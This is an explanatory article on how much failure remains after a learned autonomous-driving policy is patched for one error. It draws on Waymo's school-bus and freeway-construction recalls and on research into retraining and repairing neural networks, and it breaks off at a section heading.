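# What failure rate remains after a learned driving policy is patched for a specific error

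## What is a patch to a driving policy, and what is the residual failure rate?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a vehicle without a human driver. Companies such as Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, build much of that software from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so engineers do not write them by hand. A learned driving policy is a trained neural network, or a system built mainly from such networks, that turns sensor data into driving decisions.

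Here, a patch is any change made to stop an observed error in a learned driving policy, whether it is new code, retraining, a limit on where the vehicle may drive or a new procedure for remote staff. The residual failure rate is the number of failures from all causes, per mile or per relevant encounter, that remain after the patch. A patch can work as intended and still barely change this rate. It can also fail to stop the error it was made for. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses.

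### How developers build and train a driving policy

The older design divides driving among modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Sensors collect raw data, and a localization layer places the car on a map. A perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts their movement over the next several seconds, and a planning module picks a path. A control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Some modules are neural networks and others are ordinary code, but a person can read what passes between them, such as a list of objects with a forecast path for each. That makes debugging easier, and engineers can replace one module without changing the others.

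The drawbacks arise at the interfaces between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a perception module to improve detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a planner working from a simplified list lacks some of the information the cameras captured.

An end-to-end system treats driving as one optimization problem. Sensor data go in, a trajectory or a steering command comes out, and training adjusts everything in between at once. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the policy's outputs are on the training data. Each training step computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

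$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. No engineer decides what any particular weight is for.

Few current systems are pure cases of either design. Many systems labeled end-to-end keep structured intermediate outputs such as maps of occupied space, as Guan and colleagues stress, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls the more structured designs "modular end-to-end". Waymo places its own system between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes jointly trained components that exchange learned numerical codes but also produce explicit objects and road elements. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Systems therefore differ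 by degree in how interpretable they are, meaning how far a person can trace a decision to parts or rules they can inspect.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the two usual stages of training. The first is imitation learning, in which the network learns to predict what human drivers did, and the loss is the average gap between its output and their actions over the recorded moments. A kind of situation that fills one recorded moment in a million therefore contributes about a millionth of the loss, unless the developer gives it more weight. As a result, a policy can score very well and still handle that situation badly. Once a policy drifts from what human drivers do, it also meets situations that are rare in its data, and its errors can compound. The second stage is reinforcement learning, often in simulation. It rewards good outcomes, such as wide safety margins, and concentrates on rare cases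 collected from the fleet or generated artificially.

### Four kinds of patch

A code or rule patch changes an explicit condition, threshold, or order of priority between two goals. Waymo's school-bus remedy, as the company described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), changed an order of priority. Some cars had stopped for a bus and then moved off because the software computed that they were blocking it. After the patch, clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The filing does not specify whether that priority was set in hand-written code or in a trained component. The same release contained other changes to behavior around school buses, which makes it harder to attribute a later improvement to any one change.

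Retraining patches a policy by changing its weights. Waymo describes a cycle in which an automated evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternative behavior for those events, adds it to the training data, tests the retrained policy in simulation and deploys it after a safety review. The new examples enter the loss, and training adjusts the weights until the policy's output on those examples improves. The same weights also control driving at junctions, in weather and in traffic unrelated to the flagged event, so retraining can improve or worsen driving in those conditions too.

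An operating restriction leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the vehicle out of situations where it fails. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because the software could take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it developed a software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had responded similarly in April, when a car drove into a flooded section of road. It tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on the day of the incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The full remedy for flooded roads was still in development in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). When the developer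 lifts such a restriction, the original failure returns unless another patch is in place.

Changes to remote-staff procedures are the least visible kind of patch. Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions from the vehicle but do not steer it, and the ADS can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A patch to these procedures changes when the car requests advice, the wording of the request, or how staff answer. After a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from cars at unlit traffic signals came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. RTÉ reported that Waymo said it would refine the protocol for such requests and send the fleet information about outages, so that patch is partly procedural and partly software.

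### Failure modes, failure regions and exposure

A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause. Public notices often group failures by outcome instead. For instance, NHTSA (2025) recorded a recall of 1,212 Waymo systems whose software could let the car hit chains, gates and similar barriers. These collisions could be one failure mode, if a single weakness in detecting thin obstacles caused them all, or several.

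The failure region of a given software version is the set of situations in which that version fails. How much a failure region matters depends on how often the vehicle enters it, which is where the operational profile comes in: how often each kind of situation occurs in actual driving. Suppose that $e(s)$ is the number of times per million miles that the vehicle meets situation $s$, and $f(s)$ is the probability that the current version fails there. Then the failure rate per million miles is

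$$\lambda = \sum_s e(s)\, f(s).$$

If the software always behaves the same way in the same situation, $f(s)$ is either 0 or 1, and the failure region is the set of situations where $f(s) = 1$.

In the formula, new code and retraining change $f$, while a restriction changes $e$ but not $f$. A new staff procedure also changes $f$, but only in situations where the car requests help.

Exposure is the number of miles or encounters in which a failure could have occurred. Waymo says its fleet drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026. If a failure can occur only in a situation that arises once every 10,000 miles, four million miles include about 400 chances for it. During school holidays, exposure to school buses may fall close to zero even though mileage holds steady. The mix of situations the cars encounter can also change suddenly. On the Saturday of the San Francisco outage,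 Waymo's cars passed through more than 7,000 unlit signals, according to RTÉ.

A failure rate applies to one software version in one operational profile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, model each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of failure. They acknowledge that this is an approximation that best suits a finished version in unchanging conditions. For a thoroughly retrained network, or a move to another country, they use two unknown rates, one before the change and one after. They add that changing the learned core also changes the set of failures that a safety layer has to catch, so a patch to the core can make an unchanged safety layer more or less effective.

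### Three meanings of "nearby"

People who expect a patch to help beyond the observed error usually expect it to help in nearby situations. "Nearby" has at least three meanings here.

Two situations are close in pixels if their camera images differ very little, for instance if no pixel's value differs by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. They are close in layout if the roads are arranged similarly and the vehicles and pedestrians have similar positions and speeds. They are alike in cause if the same flaw in the system produces the error in both.

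Two driving scenes can be similar in one respect and different in another. The same junction at noon and at dusk has almost the same layout but very different pixels. Extending the stop arm on a distant school bus changes only a small part of the image, but the law requires opposite behavior when the arm is out and when it is folded, so a policy that treated the two images alike would be wrong in one of them.

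Cause is the hardest of the three to see from outside. According to Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA, the feature behind the school-bus error was meant to keep its cars from blocking public buses as well as school buses. An error at a city bus stop, with no children and no flashing lights, could therefore have the same cause as the error the fix was written for. Errors that look alike can also have different causes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. A staff member answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. To a bystander, this would have looked like the same error as in the autumn, but the cause described in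 the recall did not involve a wrong answer from staff.

It helps to define a recurrence as the same visible error happening again after the patch, whether or not the cause is the same. A patch can completely remove the failure mode it targets, and the error can still recur because another failure mode also produces it.

### What remains after the patch

The target mode is the failure mode that the patch is meant to remove. Related modes have a different cause but resemble the target in layout or involve the same parts of the system. Unrelated modes are all other failure modes that already existed. Regressions are failures that the change introduced. According to Waymo's account to NHTSA, the school-bus error was itself a regression, because the feature for keeping out of the way of buses was older and the error appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted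 the behavior of other road users.

If $T$ is the rate of the target mode before the patch and $r$ is the share of it that the patch removes, the rate afterwards is

$$\lambda_{\text{after}} = (1-r)\,T + R + U + N,$$

where $R$ and $U$ are the rates of the related and unrelated modes after the patch and $N$ is the rate of regressions. An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the patch removes 90% of the target mode, leaves the other existing modes as they were and introduces half a failure per million miles.

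| Failures per million miles | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Target mode | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Related modes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unrelated modes | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Regressions | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.7 |

The patch cut the observed error by 90% and total failures by 13%. Even a perfect patch with no regressions could have lowered the total only to 8 per million miles, because the target mode made up a fifth of all failures. If the patch had also removed half of the related modes, the total would be 7.2, a fall of 28%, so the residual rate depends a good deal on whether a fix spreads to similar errors. Regressions of 1.8 per million miles would cancel the whole gain, and the developer could still truthfully report that the original error had become ten times rarer.

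At four million miles a week, this imaginary fleet would go from eight target failures a week to fewer than one, which anyone would notice. Its total would go from 40 to about 35, a difference smaller than the ordinary chance variation between one week and the next. (The sum also counts every failure equally. A patch that swapped a harmless stall for a rarer collision would look like progress in this table.)

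A developer who fixes one error and concludes that the system now fails less often is generalizing from one case to the whole. In their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) name reasoning from the specific to the general as a known fallacy that assessors should look for. Such a conclusion can be right, but it needs further support. A developer who replays the original scene, watches the car behave correctly and then sees no repeats of the error on the road has learned something about $(1-r)\,T$, the unfixed share of the target mode. It remains open whether evidence about the observed error can also put an upper bound on any of the other three terms.

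## Have fixes to observed errors held on public roads?

Outsiders can use public documents to check two of Waymo's fixes, one for stopped school buses and one for freeway construction zones. In both cases, Waymo's cars made the same visible error again after the company had finished the update. The documents are much less informative about why the error recurred or whether it became rarer.

Most of these documents exist because of recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, along with a remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet and applies remedies itself, so its recalls are filings about a software update or an operating limit. It has sometimes made the change weeks before filing. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query to investigate the remedy.

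### School buses: the fix of November 2025

The chronology in Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA begins on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. About a week earlier, a release that changed how the software predicts other road users had reached most of the fleet. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to that release. On October 30, an internal committee approved a hotfix (a software change outside the normal release schedule), and the fleet received it in stages between November 5 and 17.

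A week after the rollout ended, NHTSA's defects office was still investigating and asked Waymo whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo then filed recall 25E084 on December 10, covering 3,067 systems. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the error, all dated between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions.

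Schools had recorded many more than 12 violations. The Austin school district had counted 19 in its school year by November 20, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times. Even if all 12 citations were among those 25 violations, 13 would remain that Waymo had not attributed to the defect. Some of the 13 may never have led to a citation. Others probably happened before the faulty release was widespread, because the Austin district's average of 1.5 violations a week implies that its count began in late August. Waymo's engineers were also investigating an increase in these events, which suggests that a few cars were already passing buses before the increase. Waymo's cars were therefore probably passing school buses for more than one reason before anyone could test the hotfix, so $R$, the rate of related failure modes in the earlier formula, was probably above zero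 from the start.

The incident in Waymo's chronology also differed from the one that first drew NHTSA's attention. In that incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a car approached a stopped bus from a side street, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. This layout is quite different from a car meeting a bus head-on, and the recall filing does not specify which layouts the defect affected.

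The first dispute over whether the fix worked concerned the rollout period. On November 5, the first day of a 12-day rollout, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had implemented software updates to resolve the problem. Community Impact, a local news outlet, reported that five of the district's 19 violations came after that letter. The district replied that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". A violation on November 10 counts against the updates only if that car already had them. NHTSA requested the exact software version in every incident, which would show whether each car had the updates, but its public notice of the recall query gives no breakdown by version.

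That explanation does not fit the twentieth Austin violation, which happened on December 1, two weeks after Waymo told the district the fix was complete.

### The same error with a different cause

The error recurred on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update, but the fix may still have worked. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it moved off only after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to its query. Nothing in the account suggests that the software moved the car to clear the way for the bus, which was the cause the hotfix addressed.

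Other parts of the system also failed. In daylight and clear weather, with the bus's red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, the car still needed an answer from remote staff. It then acted on that answer, even though its own camera images could have shown that the answer was wrong. Better training for remote staff would make a wrong answer less likely, but it would not reduce the car's uncertainty. NTSB listed another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and in March it had not yet determined a probable cause for either.

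Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus on January 12. Waymo had told Community Impact in December that its updates brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". That could well be true, but it wouldn't mean the fix removed the error, since a policy can break the law less often than people do and still break it as often as it did before the patch.

### Two counts that point in opposite directions

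On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the remedy on November 17, 2025. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, but each is misleading without exposure data.

The agency's majority compares a short period with a long one. Let $W_b$ be the number of school weeks before the fix was complete and $W_a$ the number after it, and let $q$ be the share of violations per school week that the fix removed. If the fleet stays the same size, the ratio of later incidents to earlier ones is

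$$\frac{(1-q)\,W_a}{W_b},$$

so most incidents fall after the fix whenever $q < 1 - W_b/W_a$. The faulty release was widespread for about nine weeks before November 17. From then until NHTSA opened the query there were roughly 35 school weeks, if one leaves out the usual holidays. That gives $1 - 9/35$, or about 0.74. A fix that prevented nearly three quarters of the violations per week would therefore still have left a majority of them after the remedy date. A growing fleet would make the threshold higher still, because more cars would have met more buses in the later period. If the agency's count also includes violations from before mid-September, the threshold is lower.

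Waymo's figure runs from the start of April to early November, a period with perhaps 20 school weeks because it includes the summer, when there were few school buses to pass. At the pace of autumn 2025, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in those weeks, so zero citations would still be a large improvement if the cars met buses as often as before and the district watched as closely. A citation also requires someone to record the violation. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras for this purpose, and a district without them could miss a violation.

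The two statements are more informative together. If nearly every incident led to a citation and the last one came at the end of March, the later incidents happened in about 15 school weeks instead of 35, and the threshold becomes $1 - 9/15$, or 0.4. On those assumptions, the weekly rate fell by less than 40% over the winter, and something other than the November hotfix stopped the violations in spring. Waymo says it made "significant improvements" around school buses but doesn't say when.

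If incidents continued after March without leading to citations, the hotfix did better over the winter than this calculation implies, and Waymo's later record is worse than its statement suggests. Growth in the fleet would also loosen the 40% limit. To choose between these readings, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met under each software version. In December 2025 it requested part of this data, the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. The notice that opened the recall query includes neither the number of encounters nor the number of incidents.

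### Freeway construction zones: four changes in seven months

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It added Miami the following May and Austin in September. The sequence of errors and patches below combines two Waymo recall filings. The spring entries come from the version amended on July 2, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn entries come from a November filing, as reported in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters story, and in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

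| 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of known closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from June 16 to June 29 |
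| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes | Narrowed the permitted operating conditions on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway trips in all its markets and filed a new recall |

The April patch was largely operational and dealt with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. The May failures were different because the cars were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones from the next lane. Waymo told NHTSA that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first cause resembles that of the school-bus error, in which a reasonable goal also overrode a more important one. CBS News reported a passenger's account of a car speeding up in a construction zone in May while police followed it.

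The June remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be inside one. It also changed how its cars responded to emergency vehicles in these zones, how it handled planned closures and how remote staff could help. Cars began to return to freeways on June 25, four days before the last vehicle had the new software.

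The error recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. Kelety (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying that "similar incidents" had occurred on May 18. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both service and testing. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the new incidents had followed corrective action for the earlier ones.

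This is a recurrence under the previous section's definition because the outward error was the same. It is less clear whether the June fix failed at its intended task. The published accounts are equally consistent with a fix that never covered certain kinds of closure and with a later release that undid part of the fix. Some of the autumn cars may also never have had the recalled version, since the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, 4,488 vehicles in all.

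The raw counts do not show whether closed-lane entries became rarer. Waymo reported 13 between April 11 and May 18 and 11 between October 1 and November 9, periods of similar length. But restrictions kept cars off freeways for part of the spring, and Waymo had added two cities by the autumn. Its filings do not give the freeway miles driven in either period, or the number of closures cars passed correctly. Reports of the November filing also start their count on October 1, which leaves out the first three months after the cars returned.

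Another problem with counting cars is that many entries fall on the same few dates: five on April 19, seven on May 18, and three each on November 5 and November 9. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. The 24 entries may represent only a handful of different closures. For the same reason, 100 cars that correctly pass one closure on one night provide much less evidence than 100 cars that each pass a different closure.

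Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the approved operating conditions on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three cars drove into such lanes three days later, the shortest time to a recurrence after any patch in this record. This kind of restriction depends on knowing where the closures are, and the policy remains as likely as before to fail at any closure the restriction misses.

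Waymo filed the new recall, 26E086, on November 19. At the end of that month it was still developing a remedy and had suspended all freeway trips as an interim measure. While the suspension lasts, it prevents the error only by eliminating exposure, so it doesn't show how the software would behave at the next closure. Once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, the California DMV will review the corrections and decide whether freeway trips can resume. In the meantime, Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

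### Floods and police signals

Waymo's recall for flooded roads, 26E026, also began with an operating restriction. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gives the location as San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The error was in the decision to continue, so a patch that improved only water detection would not have fixed it.

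The same day, Waymo introduced weather and map limits, which it described as an interim remedy. NHTSA's letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. Also in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The interim limits had evidently not kept the fleet out of floodwater. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, however, so these events may not count as failures of its remedy, even though driving into water on a slow city street is much the same mistake.

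The second recall of November 19, 26E087, followed a collision on May 8 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signaled it to. After passing traffic hid the officer from view, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. As with the school buses, the car stopped at first and then moved too early, but here the cause appears to be that the software did not retain an instruction once it lost sight of the person giving it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6, so the patched software had been on every car for less than two weeks when Waymo filed the recall.

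### Tesla's driver warnings and Cruise's estimate

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. A wireless software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009, citing its own early tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The update tried to change how people supervised the steering software and left the software's driving ability largely unchanged. The update's success therefore depended on how drivers responded to the warnings, which replaying a past crash in simulation could not establish.

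Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, published an estimate of how often a failure would recur, which Waymo's filings lack. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, because the software had misjudged the type of collision. In its recall filing the following month, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

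Given this estimate, an absence of repeat collisions would have proved little. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver by then. Over another five million miles with the old software, one would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions, so the most likely outcome was none, with or without the patch. For a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, one would expect a first such collision within three weeks at the higher rate and within about six months at the lower rate. Cruise could not collect such evidence because it had already halted its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

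Cruise's figure also estimates only $T$ in the earlier formula, the rate of the target failure mode before the patch. It does not measure the share of that mode the update removed or cover the other ways the car could misjudge a collision.

### Fixes with no reported recurrence

Some of Waymo's patches may well have held. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an unusual angle. In May 2024, another car in Phoenix hit a utility pole at low speed in an alley. Waymo patched both errors and filed a recall for each. In late 2024, it also patched a weakness that had led its cars to hit gates and chains, and it filed that recall in 2025.

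None of the later recalls described above concerns a towed vehicle, a pole or a gate. This is mildly encouraging, and slightly more so for gates and chains, because cars encounter them often. A pickup towed at that angle is so rare that the fleet might not have encountered another one since. Waymo changed its software's response to poles in mid-2024 but still needed a separate patch for gates and chains that autumn, although both errors involved hitting a stationary object that the car should have avoided.

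Recall records cannot be used to calculate the share of patches that held, partly because they include only a small selection of them. Developers correct many errors in routine releases and never report them to NHTSA. Even the school-bus hotfix became a recall only after Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to file. Patches for minor errors, and for errors that developers caught in testing, are mostly absent, and they may hold more or less often than the patches that led to recalls.

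Recurrences are also much easier to notice for some errors than for others. A school bus may carry cameras, and a construction crew on a freeway will usually notice a robotaxi driving through its work zone, but a car that stops a few inches from a chain across a parking lot at night leaves no public trace. None of the closed-lane entries in the autumn of 2026 caused a collision, so a crash database would have missed them all. Recall queries cannot solve this problem, because NHTSA opens them when it already has signs that a remedy has failed. Fixes to conventional software can fail too. Two weeks before the Waymo query, NHTSA opened one into Ford's software fix for rear-view cameras that froze while the car was reversing, after five owners reported frozen images in cars with the new software. The records provide no basis for saying that fixes to learned policies fail more often than fixes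 to conventional software.

Finally, there is no agreed unit for counting fixes. The June freeway recall changed recognition, priorities, speed, the response to emergency vehicles, the handling of planned closures and remote assistance. If the change to priorities worked but the change to recognition did not, another car would end up among the cones and the whole recall would be recorded as one failed remedy. The hand-signal update could be wrongly counted as a success because nobody had reported a repeat by the end of November 2026, when it had been on the whole fleet for only 24 days.

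## Does retraining on an observed error also correct similar ones?

Retraining on an observed error usually corrects some similar errors too. In simulated tests from 2026, policies retrained on one kind of failure did better in scenes they had never encountered. But they still failed in many of those scenes, and one policy hit pedestrians twice as often after the first stage of retraining as before it. How far a correction spreads depends on the features the network has learned, which engineers do not choose and cannot easily inspect.

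### How a correction spreads

Retraining starts from a set of failure examples, each of which pairs a situation with the output the developer wanted. Write $L_F$ for the loss on these examples and $L_z$ for the loss in some other situation $z$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_F$, so for a small step the loss in $z$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_z \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_F \cdot \nabla L_z.$$

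The dot product is positive when the weight changes that help with the failure examples also help in $z$, so the policy improves in $z$ without being trained there. When the product is negative, the policy gets worse in $z$. When the two situations depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect in $z$. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, derive a similar expression, with an extra matrix for how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. They use it to find the training examples that conflict with a correction.

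The formula has no term for a category such as "school bus". Suppose a developer retrains a policy on scenes in which it passed school buses with their stop arms out. The retrained policy could handle those scenes perfectly whether the network has learned a feature that responds to the arm or mainly registers a large yellow vehicle. In the first case, the correction could spread to every bus with an extended arm, and perhaps to a crossing guard's handheld sign. In the second, the policy may start stopping for parked yellow trucks and still pass a bus whose yellow side is out of view.

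The approximation holds for one small step. Over thousands of steps the gradients themselves change, so researchers have to measure the spread by experiment.

### Failures kept out of the repair

Tanno and colleagues tested whether repairing some errors also corrects similar ones in image classifiers, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They produced failures by swapping some training labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. They collected the test images the classifier got wrong, used half of them for the repair and held back the rest. They also kept a separate set of images the classifier had got right, to detect any damage from the repair.

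Their main method traces the failures to harmful training images and removes the influence of those images, which raised accuracy on the held-back failures. On MNIST, the method needed only about 20 failure examples to outperform a classifier fine-tuned with every swapped label removed, so the swapped labels were not the only cause of the failures. In another experiment, they added random noise to 30% of the training images in some classes. Removing all the noisy images, the obvious repair, did little to correct the failures. Removing the images that the method ranked as most harmful, many of them ambiguous pictures from other classes, helped more.

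They also made a preliminary comparison with fine-tuning the classifier on the failures themselves, a more direct repair that is closer to what a driving developer does. This corrected more of the held-back failures than fine-tuning on cleaned data, but accuracy on the images the classifier had originally got right was 6% lower on MNIST and 21% lower on CIFAR-10. Such a loss on inputs the repair was not meant to change is called drawdown.

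The original classifier scores 100% on that set by construction, so the repaired CIFAR-10 version must have got at least a fifth of those images wrong. Even if it had fixed every failure, its overall accuracy would have fallen unless the original had misclassified more than about 17% of all images. Testing on the held-back failures could not have revealed these new errors, because the original fails on all of those images by definition, so no change to the classifier, even a random one, could lower the score.

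### Why a driving policy is harder to correct

*LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models struggle with turns, points out that a driving policy's mistakes can compound once the car leaves the situations that human drivers reached. A classifier differs because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly errors can build up. Suppose a policy has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step of a $T$-step trip. If each mistake affects only its own step, the expected number of bad steps is $\varepsilon T$. If a mistake instead leads the car into unfamiliar situations where every later step is also bad, the expected number is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

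For the same reason, the earlier distinction between patches that change $f(s)$, the probability of failure in a situation, and restrictions that change $e(s)$, how often the situation arises, is only approximate. Retraining changes both, because a policy that drives differently also gets into different situations.

In an open-loop test, the policy proposes actions for recorded or prepared situations, but the proposed actions do not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each action, and the policy must respond to the result. Retraining can be open-loop or closed-loop in the same sense. The standard closed-loop method is DAgger (dataset aggregation). As *OPTED* (2026) explains, the developer runs the current policy, has an expert label the situations the policy reaches with the right action, adds the labeled situations to the training data and retrains.

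In simulation, the expert is often a program with access to exact positions and speeds, and its corrections can be wrong too. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) checked a widely used expert on moments just before collisions. In roughly 30% of the samples, following the expert's plan would still have led to a collision, often because the expert could only brake along a fixed path when the car needed to steer around the obstacle. A policy retrained on those samples would learn responses that don't avoid the collision.

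### RADIUM: finding new failures after each repair

The failures a developer has collected also become outdated once the policy changes. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) warn that a system can handle every failure found so far and remain vulnerable to others, which leads to overconfidence. Their method, RADIUM, alternates between searching for failures and repairing the policy.

Let $\phi$ describe the uncertain parts of a scene, such as the actions of other cars, and let $p_0(\phi)$ be the assumed probability of each possibility. The simulator runs policy $\theta$ in scene $\phi$ and assigns the run a cost $J(\theta,\phi)$, which counts as a failure if it reaches a threshold $J^*$. RADIUM samples scenes in proportion to

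$$p_0(\phi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\theta,\phi)]_+},$$

where the bracket is roughly zero for a failure and grows as the run gets safer. The search therefore favors scenes that are both plausible and bad for the current policy. It returns a varied set of failures, whereas a search for the single worst case can lead the repair to overfit. For the repair, RADIUM samples new weights that stay close to the old ones and have low cost on the failures it has found. It then attacks the repaired policy with a new search.

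Dawson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that drives with a depth camera and a partly learned controller. Across 1,000 simulated trials, the repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. In hardware trials, failures fell from five in 20 (25%) to one in 20 (5%). A result at least that favorable would occur by chance about one time in 11 if the repair had made no difference, so the simulated result is much stronger evidence.

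The test scenes came from the whole assumed distribution $p_0$, so these figures measure total failures, including any regressions, within the modeled world. They don't separately measure how well the repair worked on unseen failures of one type. The failure rate also doesn't measure how much useful driving behavior was lost in the repair. In a simulated highway task, the repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky overtaking maneuver.

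*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both the situations used in the repair and new ones, though for a hospital robot rather than a car. The repair ran until the safety constraints held on every training sample. Over 200 test trajectories, the share of safe samples rose from 74.4% before the repair to 97.8% after it.

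### A 2026 test with hidden pedestrians

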